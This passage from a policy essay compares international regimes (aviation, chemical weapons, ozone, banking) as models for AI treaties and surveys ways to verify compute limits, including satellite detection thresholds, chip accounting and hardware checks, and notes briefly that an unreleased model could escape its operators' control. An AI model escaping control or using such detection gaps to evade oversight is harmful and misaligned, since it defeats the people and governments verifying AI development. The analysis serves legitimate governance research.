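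The scores measure how well governments supervise aviation, which is only one influence on how safely airlines fly. Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training would have prevented many accidents even without ICAO. But common standards helped spread those improvements, and airlines had a strong commercial reason to adopt them.

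### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Most of the countries that lose access to foreign airspace are poor or small. The Boeing 737 MAX case tested whether other governments would also overrule the United States, which has one of the world's two largest aircraft makers and whose regulator they had long followed.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had approved the design after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on that approval.

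No country grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. China grounded it the day after the second, while the FAA was assuring other regulators that the plane was airworthy. On 12 March 2019, Britain, the EU, Australia and Singapore closed their airspace to it. The FAA said that evening that it saw no basis for a grounding and that no other regulator had given it data to justify one. Canada grounded the plane the next day, and a few hours later President Trump announced that the United States would too.

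The FAA said it changed its mind because of new evidence from the crash site and satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths. Canada also cited satellite data, so the Americans may have acted on the evidence rather than because of foreign pressure. The decision had limited practical effect outside North America because most large markets had already banned the plane from their airspace.

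The return to service is clearer evidence of lost trust. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. The EU's regulator did its own review, added conditions and did not clear the aircraft until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, and some observers attributed the delay partly to trade tensions. Boeing had estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion.

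ICAO ordered none of this. Each government used its control over its own airspace, and together they imposed costs on Boeing that the US government could not prevent. The episode is also relevant to the White House Accord, under which AI companies choose their own outside auditors. Foreign governments accepted Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft for years, then stopped trusting that certification within three days of the second crash. Grounding the planes was manageable because fewer than 400 were in service and airlines had others to fly.

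### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, would apply the aviation model to AI through an International AI Organization. It would set minimum standards and certify that a country had written them into law and was able to enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. Under one version of the standards, each country would license three things:

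- training runs above a certain size, for example 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act;
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power to train models;
- data centres above a certain capacity, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

Trade rules would provide the enforcement. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to do both to keep its own certificate. Governments are usually reluctant to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will do it. The stronger version would make punishment automatic, and a government that wanted to avoid imposing it would have to get the rules changed.

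The design answers much of the security objection because American officials would examine American laboratories, while the international staff would examine American law and the regulators who apply it. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so officials may need to know how efficient the best algorithms are to set a sensible threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without explaining it, much as intelligence agencies share a conclusion but not its source, though they admit this would be less persuasive.

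Certifying a country also means trusting its regulator, and with the 737 MAX that trust was misplaced. The FAA had experienced staff, detailed laws and a high reputation when it approved the plane. An audit of a country's laws and procedures could easily miss that its regulator deferred too much to a powerful company. The crashes revealed the mistake, and other countries had experts who could judge the evidence. Few governments could yet judge such evidence about a frontier model.

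The proposal covers only civilian AI, as the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. National AI laws often make the same exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exclusions for defence or national security across its sample, and notes that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention would be a better template than the nuclear exemptions, because it classifies aircraft by how they are used. Under the same test, a model that a company sold to both banks and the army would remain subject to civilian rules in its civilian use, while a model that the army built for itself would be exempt.

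### Would the threat of exclusion bind the United States?

Import rules such as the EU's AI Act already influence American developers. Jurisdictional certification would require the US government to act as well. Unless Congress passed a licensing law, every American model would lose access to certified markets, however careful its developer was. That would give AI companies a strong reason to lobby for the law, as American exporters lobbied for open trade after 1934.

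But the threat would be hard to believe. Airlines flew other aircraft while the MAX was grounded, but a European government that shut out all American AI would deprive its own companies of the most capable models and force them to rebuild products that depend on those models. The nearest substitutes are Chinese, and they would need certification too. A threat to ban a single model after an accident would be much more credible than a threat to ban a country's whole AI industry because its legislature had not acted.

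Refusing to sell chips would have even less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. The US chip supply is vulnerable because a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the best chips, using machines from a Dutch company. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and is unlikely to join a chip embargo against the United States. The US government can also use chips as a threat. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American technology companies, and to restrict exports of American chips to them.

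China would have different reasons to stay out. The United States already withholds its best chips from China for strategic reasons, and Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. Chinese leaders would therefore have no assurance that accepting the standards would get them chips. Chinese developers want foreign users, but they have a very large market at home. Many of them also publish their models' weights, which people in other countries can download regardless of import rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

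Exclusion from a market also works only on companies that want to sell something there. An airline earns nothing from an aircraft that stays in its hangar, but an AI developer can gain a great deal from a model it never releases, for example by using it to design better models. That model could still be stolen or escape its operators' control. Foreign regulators could threaten to ban the company's other products, but they might not know that the model existed.

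Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests are further apart on AI than on aviation. Neither the United States nor China gains a strategic advantage from badly maintained airliners, and both want the foreign planes that land at their airports to be safe. In AI, each might hope to use an international organization to learn about the other's companies. They also warn that if a key market left the stronger version of their scheme, others might follow until the trade rules became optional or the whole agreement collapsed. The United States is the most obvious such market. The scheme would need American support to survive, so it could hardly be the main way to win that support. It would put much more pressure on Britain, France and South Korea than on the United States, because their developers need both American chips and foreign customers.

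## When have governments accepted or refused other technical rules?

The prospect of losing trade helped persuade the United States to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. The treaty was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the Senate approved it, and its members would then restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that had not joined. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 to 26 on 24 April.

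Successes alone, however many, cannot prove that the trade threat was decisive, because agreements that failed may have had the same features. The United States refused two comparable schemes, a plan to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons in 2001 and new international health rules in 2025. Those refusals help show which conditions mattered and which were merely present.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

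The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains weapon ingredients that industry also uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

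Every OPCW member must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities each year, under a clause quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). In Britain, companies, universities and government bodies supply the figures. The government passes them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

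Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants to check that nobody is making or using the chemicals for banned purposes. Diplomat Magazine reported 241 industry inspections a year, and relevant plants in more than 80 countries, when the convention had 191 members (it now has 193). American and Chinese plants face the same routine inspections as other members' plants, which is more than the nuclear powers accepted for their reactors. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with countries outside the convention, and since 2000 this ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals.

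American companies had taken part in the negotiations and in trial inspections, so they knew what to expect by the time their association lobbied the Senate. Congress still added its own limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may deny a request to inspect any U.S. facility after finding that the inspection may threaten national security. The president may also reject an individual inspector as a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court may review that decision.

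The convention's most powerful check is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. A president who used the national security exception to block a challenge inspection would therefore probably break the convention. Under American law, if the site's owner withholds consent, the US government must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which requires much stronger evidence than the warrant for a routine visit.

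No president has yet had to make that choice, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have asked for improvised missions instead, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. An accuser may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return. Many members have also failed to prepare for inspections. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies they could use.

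In March 2026 France took the milder step of joining a request for clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). A government that receives such a request has ten days to explain itself but does not have to let inspectors in.

Nearly thirty years of routine inspections are good evidence that governments and companies will tolerate foreign inspectors in commercial plants, but weak evidence that a great power would open a site it wanted to keep closed.

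Chemical weapons were also fairly easy for the United States to give up. It had nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces, and in 1985 Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of the old stockpile. The army finished the destruction in July 2023. Neither the United States nor China thinks it could do without frontier AI.

### Replacing a profitable product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted a profitable product, not only its misuse. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and the gases destroyed the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Industrial countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, then agreed to phase them out completely by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The members allowed exceptions where no good alternative existed, such as asthma inhalers.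 They have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org.

Under the protocol, each government reports its own production and trade to a UN secretariat. The protocol has no inspectors, but scientists provide an independent check by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported production close to zero. A year later other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

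This episode shows that outsiders can sometimes catch cheating without entering a factory. But the illegal production went on for years before anyone noticed. That delay harmed the ozone layer but gave China no military advantage. In AI, where the leading countries are only months apart, a delay of several years would make the check almost worthless.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed regulation but began to support international limits in 1986. In March 1988, the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The company was developing substitutes that it could sell at higher prices. It also expected stricter American rules, which foreign competitors would have escaped without an international agreement. Scholars still dispute how much these commercial motives mattered compared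 with the new scientific evidence.

British and French manufacturers were less ready to switch, and their governments argued for weaker limits through the European Community. Both governments now speak in favor of global AI rules, but they were more reluctant than the Reagan administration to accept limits when their companies had more to lose.

The protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them. Later, members also stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. China and India still did not join. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to pay into a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like the nuclear treaty, the protocol put countries into two classes, but it favored the weaker class, which got later deadlines and funding.

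AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes. A developer that had to cancel its largest training run could not sell customers a product that did the same work without the risk. If researchers found a way to build equally capable models that were much easier to control, and a few companies led in using it, they might lobby for a global standard as DuPont did.

### Financial rules without a treaty

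The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes standards that have no legal force. Its best-known rule concerns capital, the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. In 1988 the committee said that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted that standard, although most had no seat on the committee.

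After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese competitors that held less. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard and signaled that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the continental European members of the Basel Committee accepted a common standard by the end of the year. The United States helped create the rule because its own banks wanted their foreign rivals to meet the same requirement.

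Compliance has been less consistent since then. Supervisors from other member countries now review each member's rules, and in 2014 they rated the European Union's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU suffered no serious penalty. American regulators did not propose the last part of the committee's third set of standards until July 2023, six months after the agreed starting date. They announced a much softer version the next year, after heavy lobbying by American banks.

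The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, also has no power to make law. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and reviewers from other countries check how well each one applies them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks and investors more cautious. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

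The same pressure has had much less effect on the United States. In 2016 the reviewers gave it the lowest rating on one standard because criminals could hide behind anonymous American companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The country has never been on the grey list.

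Because these standards are not treaties, American regulators could adopt them quickly, without a Senate vote, and could also abandon them easily.

### Two American refusals

Negotiators in Geneva worked from 1995 on a protocol to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine factories. Staff from a new international organisation would have visited some of these sites, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text even with changes.

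Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections could be true, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly, so inspectors would have needed very close access to learn anything useful. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will reject inspections in this situation. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits because their production methods and microbe strains were valuable secrets. In September 2001 journalists revealed that the US government itself had been running secret biodefence projects, including tests of a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

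The draft let governments shield sensitive information during visits, much as the chemical treaty does, but the United States still refused it. A country that stayed outside would have lost little trade. Other governments, including China, also disliked parts of the draft, and the American refusal may have spared them a difficult decision. In December, Under Secretary of State John Bolton proposed ending the mandate of the negotiating group, which has not met since.

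Trump reopened the question of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain who would run the system or which laboratories it would cover. A government that wants to check other countries' laboratories will eventually have to decide what it would let others see in its own.

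International health rules impose much lighter duties. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing any event that might become an international emergency. This is the nearest existing parallel to a duty to report AI incidents. In June 2024 governments agreed on amendments that created a new alert level, a "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The amendments also set up a committee to help members comply and arrangements to finance poorer countries.

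The amendments to the International Health Regulations would bind every WHO member that did not reject them by 19 July 2025. The United States rejected them the day before. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the terms were vague and that the WHO would gain influence over American health policy. The text gave them little reason to fear orders from the WHO, because governments may ignore its recommendations under the regulations. The amendments also gave WHO inspectors no right to enter a country without its consent.

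The change of president explains this refusal better than the terms do. The Biden administration had helped negotiate the amendments, and Trump had ordered a withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office. The United States also lost no trade by rejecting them, and no large American industry had campaigned for them.

The health regulations also failed to protect a country that complied with them. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and within days the United States, Britain and EU countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government would have a strong reason not to report a dangerous AI model if it expected other countries to respond by banning its companies' products at once.

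### Do treaties usually work?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of statistical research on the effects of treaties. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team spent ten years on the project, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that those studies covered 53 treaties.

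Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary of research findings for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their members intended. It reports no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. In those five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results; mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

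This weakens the case for the lighter AI proposals, most of which rely on reports and outside checks without penalties. Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that future treaties of this kind are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

That advice is stronger than the evidence behind it. The review left out agreements between only two countries, including the American and Soviet missile treaties with their intrusive inspections. An average can also hide a success as large as the Montreal Protocol. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the researchers converted each result to a standard score, which reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Even the finding about finance does not cover the Basel or money-laundering standards, which are not treaties.

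Data from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos help to show another possible explanation for the result on oversight. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers recorded what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and a separate group answered more than 500 questions about its design (Koremenos 2009, a working paper with the same title). This separation made the researchers less likely to read the theory's predictions into an agreement's design.

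Koremenos (2016) reports in *Monitoring provisions* that 60 percent of the agreements studied provide for some kind of monitoring. The share is 89 percent for disarmament agreements and zero for monetary agreements. Governments add monitoring mostly where they are unsure what the others are doing. They therefore monitor the agreements that are hardest to keep, and those agreements might show poor results even if the monitoring helped.

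In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) reports that 70 percent of the agreements in the sample let members withdraw. Nineteen percent have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its duties for a time without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. A host government that feared being trapped by an AI treaty and insisted on a way out would be asking for something ordinary.

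International bodies help monitor 63 percent of disarmament agreements, but fewer than a quarter of other security agreements. Koremenos also observes that powerful states sometimes secure weighted votes, or monitoring that applies only to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment clause, whereas the coffee agreements of the 1960s set out penalties in great detail. Koremenos (2011) suggests that governments leave out such clauses on purpose and rely on informal punishment. An AI treaty without written penalties might still have force if its members could punish violators informally.

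Her sample contains only agreements that governments concluded, so it cannot show why they refused others. It still helps correct opinions on the subject, which are usually shaped by a handful of famous treaties. *The COIL sample* (2016), another chapter of her book, describes this problem.

### Which conditions recur?

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who checks | What is exempt | What outsiders lose | Where industry stood |
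|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: accepted | All chemical weapons, and plants that handle listed chemicals | OPCW inspectors | In US law, any site the president closes on security grounds | Trade in the most dangerous listed chemicals | US producers in favour |
| Montreal Protocol: accepted | Production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | Governments report; scientists measure the air | Uses with no good alternative | Trade in the chemicals and some products | DuPont in favour from 1986; European producers slower |
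| Basel standards: widely applied | Bank capital | Supervisors from other members | Banks without international business | Easy access to foreign financial centres | US banks wanted rivals bound, but fought stricter rules later |
| Money-laundering standards: widely applied | Financial crime controls | Reviewers from other countries | No general exemption | Foreign capital, if listed | Banks bear the cost but need foreign partners |
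| Biological weapons protocol: US refused, 2001 | Biodefence sites, laboratories, vaccine plants | A new international organisation | Information that the host shields during a visit | Little | US drug companies against routine visits |
| Health amendments: US refused, 2025 | Preparation for pandemics and response to them | Mostly governments themselves | WHO advice, which nobody has to follow | No trade | No large industry in favour |
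| Nuclear safeguards in weapon states: accepted | Civilian sites that the state lists | IAEA inspectors | Anything with national security significance | No trade | Foreign competitors wanted US firms inspected too |
| Aviation standards: accepted | National supervision of civil aviation | ICAO, the FAA and the EU | Military, customs and police aircraft | Foreign routes | Airlines and manufacturers needed foreign markets |

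The clearest difference between the acceptances and the refusals is how much governments had to lose by staying outside. Outsiders stood to lose trade, capital or routes under the chemical, ozone, financial and aviation regimes, but little or nothing under the two schemes that the United States refused. The exception is the nuclear powers' voluntary offers, which they made to win support for a treaty.

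This condition is harder to apply to the United States, the largest economy, as the grey list shows. The chemical treaty is the best example of such a threat affecting American companies. It affected them because 65 other countries had ratified first, enough to bring the treaty into force without the United States.

Leading companies also supported the rules on chemicals, ozone and aviation, while drug companies opposed the biological protocol. This support is not fully independent of the first condition, since the American chemical industry lobbied for its treaty partly to protect its exports. Some AI executives also want international standards, but no American developer currently loses a foreign customer because its government has not joined an AI treaty.

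Every accepted arrangement with international inspectors gave the United States some way to protect its most sensitive sites. The biological protocol also did, but it still failed, so such protection may be necessary but is not enough to secure consent.

Governments may also refuse rules that place only a light burden on them. The United States lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants, yet it refused health rules that involved no such inspections. Anyone predicting these decisions only from how far each rule limits Vattelian sovereignty would have expected the reverse.

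The evidence for some conditions comes from a single case. Only the ozone regime had companies ready to sell a substitute, and it is the only case in which money from richer countries clearly brought in reluctant ones. The health amendments also promised financial help, but this did nothing to attract a country that would expect to pay. Low military value helps explain the chemical treaty, but a later US administration rejected inspections for biological weapons even though President Nixon had renounced those weapons in 1969. Standards without legal force have spread widely in finance, where banks need one another's business every day, but that success may not carry over to AI laboratories that would rather not deal with one another.

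Both refusals came from Republican administrations in their first year. Party alone cannot explain them, because Reagan's government signed the ozone protocol and the first President Bush's signed the chemical convention. China accepted all four regimes in chemicals, ozone and finance, and it never had to give a final answer on the biological protocol. The comparison therefore provides much more evidence about what makes Washington refuse than about what would make Beijing refuse.

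## Could a state prove compliance without exposing its secrets?

The United States has accepted international inspectors only when it could keep them out of its most sensitive sites. That compromise is harder to repeat for AI because civilian and military work can share a data centre. An agreement would be easier to accept if inspectors could confirm that a company was complying without seeing the model, the training data or any military work. Engineers have designed ways to do this, but a determined government could still defeat most of them. Counting chips, visiting data centres and protecting whistleblowers could begin much sooner, although the visits would put more secrets at risk.

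### What could inspectors measure?

An AI agreement could set rules for chips, data centres, training runs or tests before release. Chips and data centres are the easiest to check because they are physical objects. A rule on training runs would usually cap the number of computing operations, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they can't be run until a model exists, and by then someone could steal it.

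According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check both that declared chips did the work their owners reported and that nobody is using undeclared chips on a large scale.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, three based on technology and three on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same ground and gives more weight to physical inspections. The table combines the two reports. Its last column is based on the access each method needs.

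| Method | What it can show | What it may reveal | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Large data centres and signs of hidden projects | Whatever the watched state fails to hide | In use | Needs no consent, but hostile |
| Chip accounting | How many chips a country has, who owns them and how busy they are | Computing capacity | Declarations could start now; remote checks need more secure chips | Low to moderate |
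| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present and switched on | Capacity and layout, and more if inspectors see code | Ready | High |
| Secure checks on hardware | What the chips were doing | Little if they work, a great deal if someone breaks them | Mostly years away | Moderate once installed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Anything a member of staff knows, unless the rules are narrow | Ready, but effectiveness uncertain | Moderate |

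### Finding undeclared data centres

Intelligence agencies can look for data centres without anyone's permission, using satellites, intercepted communications and informants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. In the test behind this figure, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. One test with four small sites can't fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection if a government deliberately hid it.

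Sales records narrow the search for chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers just 15 percent of the chips, though its researchers were looking only for large sites.

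Intelligence is also hard to share. If the United States accused China of running a secret project based on an informant's report, it could not easily prove the charge to other governments without exposing the informant.

### Accounting for every chip

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, partly because a company can train one model across several sites. So few companies make advanced chips and their main components that an agency could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Existing chips are harder to track, because the agency would depend on owners to declare them.

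The agency would then have to account for nearly all the chips' time, month after month. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm what the chips did for all but 200,000 of those hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a realistic but optimistic training speed for the H100. At that speed, the unconfirmed hours would allow about 7 × 10^23 operations. This is below a cap of 10^24, but a second gap of the same size would take the total above it.

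A country can account for its chips without revealing how a company trains its models. The accounts reveal how much computing power the country has, but its rivals mostly know that already. Each entry is only as reliable as the evidence for it, though, and checking an entry can require much more access.

### Letting inspectors in

Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. But a camera cannot show whether a chip is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

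One way to check that a site isn't training large models is to limit the speed of the connections between its chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so inspectors could approve connections that are fast enough to serve customers but too slow for efficient training, without looking at any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The limit would also stop permitted training at the same site, and it would work less well if engineers learned to train over slower connections.

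In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, unusually close access. METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before METR published. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

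The public learned METR's conclusion without learning Anthropic's methods, which is roughly what a treaty would need. But METR's researchers saw sensitive material at Anthropic's invitation. The US government would be very unlikely to offer Chinese inspectors the same access, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust a report that an American company had redacted.

National inspectors could check compliance instead, as in the certification scheme modelled on aviation. Chinese law is closer to this than US law. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the Chinese public, the technology analyst Poe Zhao said in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory during training.

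### Secure checks on the hardware

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check what chips are doing while keeping the contents confidential. Security features inside a chip could log traces of its activity. Network taps, which are devices outside the chips, could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure electricity use, while computers that both sides trust repeat samples of the declared work to check whether the figures are consistent.

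To make such repetition possible, a company would regularly save copies of its model during training and record the data it used between copies. A checker would start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the following copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of proof as still needing research and development. The checker needs access to the model and the data, so it must work on computers that neither government can use to steal them. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

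American companies design most advanced AI chips, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a security feature inside one also served American intelligence. Network taps may be more acceptable, because both governments could examine the design and add the devices to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. The recording would provide raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the work was allowed.

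Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states could bypass the hardware checks until engineers make substantial progress. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal security features for chips, and reports no known significant progress in the following year. Until the hardware checks are more secure, a government that wants strong evidence about a rival's training runs will have to ask for intrusive inspections and accept them in return.

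### Whistleblowers and interviews

Thousands of people may work on a frontier model, and any of them could report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A small, carefully chosen team could keep quiet, and a government that ran the project itself could punish anyone who spoke. Interviews have a similar weakness because some people are good at lying.

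Baker and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by having staff report privately and only on matters the agreement covers. The US government might let American staff report this way to an American agency, but it would be much less likely to let Chinese officials question them.

### Testing a model without copying it

Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models before release in a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The tester would not see the model's weights, and the developer would not see the test questions. Simple versions may be available soon, though current chips may not be secure enough against a foreign intelligence service.

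A secure test can still give the wrong result. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that allows too little can miss a dangerous ability (AISI's *More compute, more capability*). Two governments would therefore have to agree on how much computing power to allow as well as on the questions. The exchange on testing methods that Bessent expects with China would be a sensible place to start.

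### Cheaper training makes violations harder to find

A cap on computing works only if a forbidden training run needs a data centre large enough to find. The table shows how long a run would take, based on the MIRI draft's figure for the speed of an H100, and which data centres satellites can find when nobody is hiding them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s or equivalent | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | Can satellites find the site? |
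|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | With difficulty |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years | No |

These times cover only the final run. Developers also need computing power for experiments beforehand, so a real project would be somewhat easier to notice.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which until recently seemed a reasonable threshold for frontier models. Some had taken far fewer. McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computing, and that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25, as the Chinese technology site IT之家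 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The table shows how much harder the lower threshold would make inspection. In four months, 1,000 chips could complete a run of that size, and satellites would struggle to find them.

The threshold would have to keep falling. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability drops to a third every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. A level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slower rate, and in about 15 months at the faster one. Either change could come before engineers finish the secure hardware. Progress can also be sudden. Another estimate in the draft is that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor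 of about seven.

The size of the first training run is also a worse guide to a model's ability than it used to be. When officials drafted the EU's AI Act, that run used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now improve models a great deal with further training.

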